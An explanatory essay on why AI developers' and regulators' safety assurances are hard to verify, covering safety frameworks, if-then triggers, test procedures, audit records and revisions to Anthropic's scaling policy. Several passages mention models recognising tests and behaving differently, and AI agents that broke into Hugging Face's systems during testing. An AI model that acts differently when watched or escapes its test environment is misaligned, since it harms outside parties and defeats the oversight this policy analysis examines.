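# Published triggers, public tests and auditable records as grounds for trusting AI developers and regulators

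## What is being asked of AI developers and regulators

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and computer code, answer specialist questions and increasingly operate other software for users. Before releasing a new model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a weapon. Much of this testing still takes place inside the companies, as Business Standard reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The company then interprets its own results and tells the public that the model is safe enough to use.

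Many critics, some officials and some of the companies themselves now say that nobody should have to rely on the developer's word. They want the developer to state in advance which findings would oblige it to act, test for them in a way that outsiders can judge, and keep records that others can inspect afterwards. The demand extends to governments, because a regulator that examines a model in private and then declares it acceptable is also asking people to take its word. Under Executive Order 14409, the United States government uses a classified threshold of cyber capability to select certain models.

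### From a trained model to a release

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants to know whether it can carry out a multi-step network attack. This means breaking into a network, moving from one machine to the next and reaching a target someone chose beforehand, without a person supplying the steps in between. The developer has already published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the framework, the developer lists this capability and promises not to release any model that has it until stronger safeguards are in place.

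Real frameworks contain entries of roughly this kind, though the consequences differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, compares a dozen frameworks. In the version of OpenAI's framework it describes, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then add safeguards and security controls. If a model could open up new routes, it reaches "Critical", and OpenAI halts further development until its protections meet a specified standard. Meta used "High" for a level at which it would not release the model.

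In the example, the developer's engineers build a simulated network and give the model a harness, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions during a test. They count how often the model reaches the target. An outsider who reads the score has to take the company's word that the engineers tried hard to draw out the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it could also result from a poorly designed harness, a short time limit, or the model recognising the test and behaving differently. Bengio and colleagues say this last problem has become more common.

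Outside testing helps only as far as the testers' working conditions allow. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) describes the experience of SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses what models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the Astra model before public release, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit. It got four days. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. These conditions are publicly known because SecureBio published them with its work.

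Next the developer compares the result with its framework. If the model reached the target in three runs out of ten, the developer must decide whether that means it "can" carry out the attack. Bengio and colleagues note that frontier safety frameworks, unlike safety rules in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Developers can choose a cautious interpretation, as several did in 2025 when they announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold and applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution. Outsiders had little way to tell whether that caution was warranted, or whether other companies with similar results had stayed silent.

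If the developer concludes that the model has the capability, it adds protections. It may train the model to refuse requests for help with attacks, monitor how customers use it, or restrict who gets access. Then it tests again, and someone senior decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An outsider has to believe that the protections work and that the people who made the decision had the test results at the time. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

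Finally, the developer publishes a system card, a report that describes the model, the tests and their results. This has become common practice, but NPR found that details of how the company reached its results can be scant. Reports by outside evaluators may not supply those details either. Evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what their reports include or leave out. Readers also rely on the company's word that the model it tested is the one it put on sale. Developers often test, fix and retest a model, so several versions may exist by release day.

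### The trigger, the test and the record

What the public holds at the end of this process is an *assurance*: a statement that a system or process is safe, offered without the means to check it. An assurance may be perfectly true. The complaint is that a true one and a false one look alike from outside. (Safety engineers use the word in nearly the opposite sense. For them an "assurance case" is a documented body of evidence and argument, often one that a regulator must accept before a plant or an aircraft may operate.)

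A *trigger* is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires a stated action once it is met. The most common kind is a capability threshold, such as the ability to carry out the network attack. A trigger and its action together form an *if-then commitment*. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or even further development if it needs time to implement them. Part of the appeal is political, because people who disagree about whether dangerous AI is close can still agree on what should happen if a model has a particular ability, and developers whose models lack that ability don't have to add the mitigations or delay their work.

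The *test procedure* establishes whether the condition holds. It consists of the tasks, the way the engineers set up and prompt the model, the scoring rule, and the decision rule that turns a score into a yes or a no. In the example, only the decision rule was missing. If the developer had written down beforehand that three successes in ten count as having the capability, the result would not have needed interpretation.

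An *auditable record* is a log, report or file kept so that someone other than its author can check who did what, and when. A dated log of every run would show whether engineers ran the attack test ten times or ran it forty times and reported only the ten that suited them, and whether the safeguards came before or after the release. The record's usefulness depends on the trigger and the test, because even an auditor with a complete log cannot tell whether the company kept its promise if the promise never specified what result would count.

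### Verification, transparency and trust

Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likely truth people can assess using evidence and arguments. The evidence should be able to raise or lower a reasonable person's confidence, by more in some cases than in others, but it need not amount to mathematical proof. The paper lists several claims as typical of AI developers, including "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", which an inspector could check against the logs. It is hard to think of a document that would refute another claim on the list, "Broadly, we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests".

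Brundage and colleagues define transparency as making information about a developer's operations or systems available to people inside and outside the organisation. A company can publish a great deal of such information and still leave its central claim uncheckable. For example, a 200-page system card might state that the model "did not show concerning capability" in network attacks but omit the harness, the number of runs and the level that would have caused concern. Readers would have no way to tell whether the statement was right. Independent auditors, on the other hand, could verify a claim using evidence the public never sees. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have justifiable worries about commercial secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse, and they propose giving such auditors privileged, secure access to the private material.

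To find what is missing in a given case, they borrow a scheme from safety engineering that separates the claim, the evidence for it, and the argument linking the two. For the network attack, the claim is that the model falls short of the threshold, and the evidence is a set of failed runs. Even after publishing every log, the developer would still have to explain why failure on a simulated network means that the model would also fail on a real one, with a determined attacker using the model.

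Brundage and colleagues use "trust" to mean the confidence one party gains in another's claims from evidence about their accuracy. On this definition, verification is a source of trust, and the aim is to have as much trust as the evidence supports. They compare this with air travel, where passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions that surround an aircraft rather than on the manufacturer's safety campaigns. Most passengers could not inspect the aircraft themselves.

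Relying on institutions to check AI companies raises the question of who checks the institutions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind California's frontier AI law as one in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify what the companies say. If such a body publishes only its conclusion, the public must still rely on an assurance, although from a source with less to gain from a favourable answer.

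### Where the demand came from

By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed them. In a paper that year, Brundage and colleagues from OpenAI, Google, several universities and a number of policy institutes recommended, among other things, a task force on third-party auditing and standards for audit trails in safety-critical uses of AI. They argued that verification is also in companies' own interest, because a developer that cannot verify its rivals' safety claims has reason to suspect them of cutting corners and to cut corners itself. They conceded that some important claims cannot be verified, and that checking claims would not be enough without governments and standards bodies to shape developers' incentives.

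In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, the first major commitments by such companies to a government. The fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), includes security testing before release, "carried out in part by independent experts", and public reports on what each system can and cannot do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out from material the companies had published up to the end of 2024. They first had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, because the original wording gave no way to decide whether a company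 had complied.

The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model). These figures measure what an outsider could confirm, which may be less than what the companies did. Wang and colleagues gave no credit where they found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments obliged the companies to publish anything. A company with excellent but undisclosed security would have scored zero on security. This matters for the argument about assurances because, two years after the promises, the public could not distinguish such a company from one that had done nothing.

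The commitments 16 companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 came closer to an if-then form. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep risks below those thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA, adds a requirement that the White House promises lacked: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." It does not specify who should be able to assess this. Companies may also withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, provided they share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. According to the UK government, 27 nations agreed at the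 end of the summit to develop shared risk thresholds.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, and describe if-then commitments as a key part of them. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for the same few components in the published policies: capability thresholds, security for model weights, limits on how a model may be deployed, and conditions for halting deployment. Bengio and colleagues found that external assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remained limited, partly because the frameworks were so new and no standardised external audit existed.

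In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, had entered outside systems during tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Frameworks had listed network attacks by unaided models as a future possibility, and such attacks now had victims. Few people had thought to question the assurance that tests of dangerous abilities stay inside the test environment, and the incidents showed that it could fail.

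The companies responded with more promises of outside scrutiny. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment. An essay by Google DeepMind's chief executive had prompted the talks in July. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The terms came out in November, and many safety researchers were disappointed, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four chosen organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

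OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It does grant considerable access. Depending on what each assessment needs, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says this can include source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models. There is no agreed answer on whether this amounts to what Altman promised, because in September nobody had written down what "employee-like" would include.

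## Why assurances are said not to be enough

The case against relying on a developer's assurance rests on four premises:

1. Whoever gives the assurance gains from one answer and can change the promise behind it.
2. Outsiders lack the access they would need to check it.
3. When several independent parties can check a claim, people have grounds for believing it that do not depend on the claimant's goodwill.
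4. Checking gives them those grounds only if the developer fixed and published the trigger and the test method before anyone knew the result.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 4, because it requires publication. Someone could accept the other three and still prefer that a few outside experts do the checking in private.

### The developer's interest in the answer

A developer can sell a model only after deciding that it is safe enough to release, so it has an interest in reaching that decision even if everyone involved is honest. This interest makes its assurance weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that developers always call safe models safe, but also call unsafe models safe nine times in ten, perhaps out of optimism. A listener who initially thinks a model is 50% likely to be safe should raise that estimate only to about 53% on hearing the assurance.

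Under Premise 1, the developer can also change its promise, and the best-documented case is Anthropic's pledge to pause training. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, which set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system in the original text "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures.

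The pledge always allowed exceptions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how these widened. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. The second let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. This clause was in a footnote, and many people took the pledge as binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

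Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. The policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights is only among the recommendations, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own. The company still promises to delay development and release in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024,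 into one.

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that a single company might be unable to achieve the later safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

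These reasons rest on a collective-action argument. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report another motive for the change, which amounts to premise 1 stated from inside the company: because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force a pause, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it.

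Opinions on the change differ. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes the company as giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment nobody will follow. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

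The premise holds on either view, since it doesn't require the change to have been unwise or dishonest. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree before the company dropped the pledge. But outsiders could see the change, because the company publishes every version of the policy with a log of changes.

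One objection to premise 1 is that developers already have strong reasons to be truthful. A company that hides a dangerous result risks losing customers and staff, lowering its share price and being sued by people it harms. A public promise gives it more to lose. There is evidence that these incentives work. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

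A developer's reputation suffers only for what people find out, and lawsuits mostly come after the harm. In a large enough catastrophe, the damages could exceed anything a company could pay. The reputational penalty for changing a promise may also be small. In September, Olson (2026) reported in the Axios article *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Anthropic was about to file for a share sale at a valuation of $2 trillion, seven months after it dropped the pledge. In its proposals for legislation, published in June as the *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) treats liability as an addition to outside checking. It argues that complying with a federal safety regime should not give developers immunity from lawsuits under state law, and that they should also face penalties for false statements and submit to independent evaluation.

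### What outsiders can see

*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls the problem in premise 2 "verification asymmetry", meaning that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. Jake Taylor helped establish the US government's AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, so his evidence is partly first-hand. He writes that the effort needed evaluation teams working inside and alongside the companies, but the small team it assembled had neither the funding nor the access. Taylor now runs a company that develops AI meant to produce results people can trust, so he has a commercial interest in demand for verification. That is more reason for caution about his remedies than about his account of what his team lacked.

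Taylor also points out that Hugging Face had found and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI realised that the intruders came from one of its own tests. OpenAI had full access to its own systems, so a lack of permission cannot have caused the delay. Taylor compares current practice with testing a silicon wafer only at the end of the production line, where the manufacturer learns that it failed but not which step went wrong. He wants evaluators to take measurements throughout development.

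At least one developer, Anthropic, agrees. It wrote in its June framework that "self-assessment is not enough," while conceding that there is not yet a mature set of independent evaluators. It recommended that the law require large developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator. The evaluator would receive unredacted reports, have access to the developer's most capable models, be able to question the company, and publish a review.

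The admission is somewhat credible because it is inconvenient for the company, but Anthropic commits itself to less than it recommends the law require. Version 3.0 of its policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that a safety researcher could not judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust decide whether a report meets those conditions. When the policy came out, the company said that none of its current models required such a review, although it was running pilots. Williams and Freund conclude that for now Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Since a revision in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review.

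Giving outsiders access to a developer's files would not solve every problem. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for overseeing AI, starting with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model that outsiders cannot examine because its maker claims trade secrecy, and a court could fix that by ordering disclosure. Rost argues that even full access to the weights and training logs does not resolve the problem for frontier models that behave differently under test. The comparison is one author's rating of six cases, and Rost presents the pattern as a hypothesis, noting that the most capable systems in the sample also have some of the weakest oversight. It still gives a reason to read premise 2 narrowly, as a claim that outsiders need access in order to check,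 since access may not be enough.

### What independent checking adds

Mathematics offers the clearest example of a claim that people can accept without trusting whoever makes it. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and supplied proofs that a computer can check. As Taylor points out, anyone can download the proofs and verify them in minutes. Readers who distrust OpenAI therefore have as much reason to believe the theorems as those who trust it.

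No comparable proof exists that a model cannot break into a network. Evaluators can only try to make it succeed and report how hard they tried. Several evaluators are more useful than one because they are likely to use different harnesses and approaches, and because they do not all gain from the same answer. The benefit shrinks if they depend on the same funding source or copy each other's methods, since evaluators who share a badly designed harness can all reach the same wrong result.

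This leads to the objection that checks only move the need for trust. Someone who doubts OpenAI's word must now believe the evaluator, and must also believe that the evaluator's test measures what it claims to measure. Reporting on public distrust suggests that this is a practical problem. According to Olson, when leading American AI companies endorsed a possible pause in September 2026, critics responded that few people trusted the companies or the safety advocates who had come from inside them. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said that Anthropic's chief executive was surely sincere in proposing new rules but that the rules would also be good for his business. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had repeatedly dismissed calls for oversight as an attempt by the companies to capture their regulators. Olson cites statements by investors, officials and executives rather than opinion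 polls, so the evidence shows distrust among influential people, some of whom have business interests of their own.

The distrust extends to the evaluators. Many safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, accept free use of the companies' models, or take money from funders concerned with human extinction. After Anthropic suggested METR as a possible outside evaluator, sceptics responded by listing financial and personal ties between the two organisations. Olson reports that Anthropic's competitors would consider METR disqualified by these ties.

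Two earlier works, neither about AI, develop the objection further. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust*, her BBC Reith Lectures of 2002, that targets, audits and disclosure requirements had not restored trust in British institutions and had sometimes pulled professionals away from their real work. In her view, people should aim to place their trust in those who are trustworthy, and more information does not help them if they cannot assess it. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had spread across public life and had often become a ritual. He wrote that auditors tended to examine an organisation's internal controls instead of the work those controls were meant to govern. Organisations learned to make themselves easy to audit, and audits reassured the public whether or not anything had improved.

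Power's description fits at least one existing check quite closely. Anthropic commits to an outside review of its compliance with its own policy about once a year, and says the review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore find every procedure in order without judging whether the models are dangerous. The organisation Fathom instead promotes a system in which government-licensed bodies would use their own tools to examine the models. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* likens this to an independent crash test rather than an audit of a company's paperwork.

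The reply to the objection is that it matters whom the public trusts. A developer loses money if it finds its own model unsafe, while an evaluator with secure funding does not. Anthropic's June framework acknowledges that companies might shop around for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The public would still have to rely on somebody, but that somebody would have less reason to prefer one answer. O'Neill's argument also supports part of the demand. If people should place trust where there is evidence of trustworthiness, they need evidence they can assess, such as a review that states where the evaluator disagreed with the company. Her warning applies to long reports that nobody can use. Premise 3 therefore holds for evaluators who examine the model and have secure enough funding to give an unwelcome answer,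 but it gives little support to audits in general.

### Fixing the test before the result

Premise 4 depends on how much freedom a developer has once it has seen a result. A rule might require the developer to act if its model succeeds in at least three of ten attempts at a network attack. A model that succeeds 30% of the time will fall short of three successes in about 38% of ten-run batches by chance. If the developer may run five batches and report whichever it likes, there is about a 91% chance that at least one falls short. An honest evaluator who sees only the reported batch would confirm that result. A developer can get a similar effect without hiding anything, by deciding afterwards that the harness was unrealistic or that three successes are too few to matter.

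Regulators in other fields guard against this. Karnofsky (2024) notes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires studies of a drug's effects on predefined indicators of health. If a drug fails on the chosen indicator, the company cannot simply switch to one on which it succeeded.

Events at Anthropic in February 2026 show why the timing matters. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out confidently was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold, which concerned models able to do the work of an entry-level researcher, and kept only a much higher one. Williams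 and Freund note that the company had promised to produce a case showing how it had reduced the risk if a model crossed the lower threshold, and that it no longer makes this promise. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its new risk reports may include some of what such a case would have contained. Nothing in the public record shows that the test results caused the change, but the company removed the threshold when its models were close to it, and outsiders cannot rule out a connection.

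Karnofsky makes the strongest case against demanding precise commitments in advance. A nuclear regulator can quantify a limited set of accidents that damage a reactor core, but AI could contribute to many kinds of harm. The AI systems that cause most concern do not exist yet, so there are no incidents to count and no proven safety programmes to copy. Solid evidence may not be available until dangerous systems exist, and developing mature risk management could take decades. Karnofsky thinks it is neither appealing nor realistic to hold back AI development for that long, as some people propose, or to hold back regulation, as others do. He proposes that companies release vague and incomplete commitments, notice what goes wrong and improve them, as software firms do with early products. He thinks critics should ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists and eventually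 resolves the open questions, instead of attacking its lack of rigour.

He later led the work on version 3.0, and the policy has since changed at the pace he recommends. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in July, was the fourth revision in less than five months. Two of the four changed the remaining threshold for automated AI research. The April version clarified that a doubling in the rate of overall AI progress would count, but a doubling in researchers' productivity would not. The July version excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that the overall rate of progress stays steady. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both changes look like honest attempts to say what the company means, but each also ruled out a reading under which a model could have crossed the threshold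 sooner.

Iteration is compatible with premise 4 if the developer commits to interpreting each test result under the version of its framework in force when the test began. It may then revise the framework every month, and outsiders can still judge each model against the rules that applied to it. Karnofsky's argument refutes the demand for perfect or permanent thresholds, but it doesn't justify letting a developer change a threshold between seeing a score and interpreting it.

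A more technical objection concerns the tests. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations it had specified beforehand and began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative", and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Evaluators learn during testing, and a fixed list of tasks could stop them from pursuing a danger nobody had expected.

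A minimum standard would avoid most of this. The developer would write down the tasks, the harness and the decision rule shortly before testing each model. It could add tests or be more cautious than the rule requires, but it could not replace a test whose result it disliked. Definite rules also make it possible to notice failures that would be missed under vague ones. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, which it could notice only because the policy set a three-month interval. It also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

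The incentive that Williams and Freund describe is harder to address. If a developer must pause when its model crosses a threshold while competitors continue, the people who interpret the test are under pressure to find that the model has not crossed it. A stricter rule increases that pressure. Giving the decision to an outsider would help with the interpretation, but the developer would still have to pause while its competitors continued. Anthropic itself concludes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

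Premise 4 requires the developer to publish the trigger and the method as well as fix them in advance. The best objection to publishing them is that a confidential check may be enough. Most people could not evaluate a test of network attacks, and some of those who could are attackers. An expert with full access, a duty of confidentiality and the freedom to announce a bad result might protect the public better than publication would. The expert could also hold a dated copy of the unpublished test plan, so that the developer could not change it later without someone noticing.

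This is largely right about whether a company kept its promise, but when the question is whether the promise was any good, a private check gives the public one expert's assurance in place of the company's. If the expert's test is too easy, nobody else can notice, and the several independent parties of premise 3 have been reduced to one. Regulators who work on the public's behalf usually publish more than a verdict. Rost rates the FDA's accountability for AI medical devices as strong, citing its public decision summaries, advisory committees, adverse event database and power to withdraw a product.

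Anthropic's June framework takes a middle position. It would let developers redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but a reader of the public report should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar overall conclusion to someone who had seen everything. Taylor would go further and have the government publish some of its tests, arguing that cryptography has long relied on public algorithms. He wants these tests to run alongside the government's classified ones, not replace them.

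## When a trigger is precise enough to check

Publishing a trigger in advance achieves little if two honest people can look at the same test result and disagree about whether the model has met it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023) suggested that developers define thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. The document listed this as one of several optional practices.

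The criterion requires agreement, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy. Observers could agree that a model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly even if the questions had nothing to do with danger. The criterion also assumes that observers have the same information, so the classified US threshold could satisfy it among officials even though nobody else can see it. Still, anyone can apply the criterion to a published sentence, and many sentences fail. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from OpenAI's framework that reasonable people could interpret differently.

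### What a trigger can measure

The simplest trigger is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's frontier AI law sets the threshold at 10²⁶. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing it will need, so the rule can apply before the model exists. But the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model can do. Pistillo cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly cost less than $6 million to train and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

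Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, therefore recommend using training compute only as an initial filter, or *screen*, to decide which models get a closer look. OpenAI already separates screening from the closer look. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law, depends on legal compute thresholds, while the company's own Preparedness Framework does not.

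The other candidates look more directly at what a model can do or at the harm it might cause:

| Trigger | Can developers know it before training? | Would observers agree? | How closely does it track harm? | How easily can a developer avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations | Yes, approximately | Mostly, if they can see the training records and agree what to count | Loosely | Fairly easily, by training more efficiently |
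| Benchmark score | No, though past models allow a guess | Yes, once the developer fixes the setup and the pass mark | Moderately, if the tasks resemble real attacks | Easily, by making little effort to draw out the model's best performance |
| Measured help to novices | No | Yes on the numbers, less so on their meaning | Fairly closely, because real people attempt a task | Less easily, though the choice of task and comparison group matters |
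| Expert judgement | No | Often not | Closely, if the experts are good | Easily, if the developer chooses the experts |
| Estimated risk | Only as a forecast | Rarely, because they would make different assumptions | Directly, if the estimate is right | Easily, by making optimistic assumptions |

No row does well in every column, and the triggers that track harm most directly are often those observers would disagree about. Specialists seem to have concluded that one type of threshold is not enough. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports the views of 166 experts, who responded in late 2024 to 98 statements about thresholds. They generally agreed that there should be several types, each with its own purpose, and that more than one group of stakeholders should set them.

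### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Regulators in aviation and nuclear power set risk thresholds, which are limits based on both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Koessler and colleagues cite the US rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

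A comparable limit for AI might cap the increase in the probability that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage. A company would then have to state how much harm it would accept. Under a capability threshold, a developer could refuse to release any model that completes a network attack half the time without explaining why half is the right figure, or how many additional attacks it would tolerate from a model just below the threshold. Koessler and colleagues add that a risk limit makes motivated reasoning about acceptable risk harder, and that it doesn't tie developers to particular safeguards before anyone knows which ones work.

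They nevertheless advise companies to base most decisions on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable. A company that must stay below a risk limit also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. They recommend that a company first choose a risk limit, then map how a model could lead to harm, and set the trigger at the level of capability where the risk would exceed the limit. They want the risk limit to inform the choice of trigger without dictating it, and they think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk society should accept.

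The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also calls capability thresholds a compelling compromise. The Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, found that the published thresholds for biology were mostly slight variations on the same idea. If so, companies could adopt a common test without first settling a deep disagreement about what they are afraid of. Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit would let outsiders check the model against the threshold and criticise the derivation separately, but only if the company publishes both.

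### Rewriting an if-then commitment

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, which introduced if-then commitments, includes an example that is reasonable but leaves much undefined. In its short form, if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers have no easy way to get such help from it. Readers could disagree about who is a novice, what "easy" means, and whether a model has walked someone through a task if it gives correct instructions that the person fails to follow.

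Karnofsky answers the last of these questions in a fuller version of the trigger, which is the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively until that person would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The trigger now depends on what a person could achieve with the model, so a model that recites facts nobody could use does not qualify. It also excludes less destructive weapons. However, "substantial chance" is no clearer than "easy", and nobody could carry out the test as described, because a participant would have to build the weapon.

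Testers therefore need a harmless substitute. The developer might specify that people with no laboratory experience will attempt a safe procedure requiring similar skills, and that anyone who completes it within a set time has succeeded. Observers can then count successes, but they have to infer from the safe procedure how much the model would help with the dangerous one. A model might help greatly with routine laboratory work and be useless for the other stages of making a weapon. The volunteers may also be less determined than a terrorist.

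Some novices in a test of a model would succeed with only a search engine. If the developer adds a comparison group that can use the internet but not the model, the difference between the groups' results measures what the model contributes. That difference depends on what the comparison group may use. If its members can use last year's models, each new model could add only a little and stay below the threshold while the total help available to a novice kept growing.

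The trigger also needs numbers. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the developer must act unless the trial rules out, with 95% confidence, an increase of ten percentage points in the success rate. Two statisticians with the same data and formula would then reach the same verdict. But if 10% of people succeed unaided, a model that gives no help would trigger action about a third of the time, because results from groups of 100 vary that much by chance. With 400 people in each group, false alarms would fall below one in a hundred, but the trial would cost more and, like Anthropic's laboratory trial, might not end until more powerful models had appeared.

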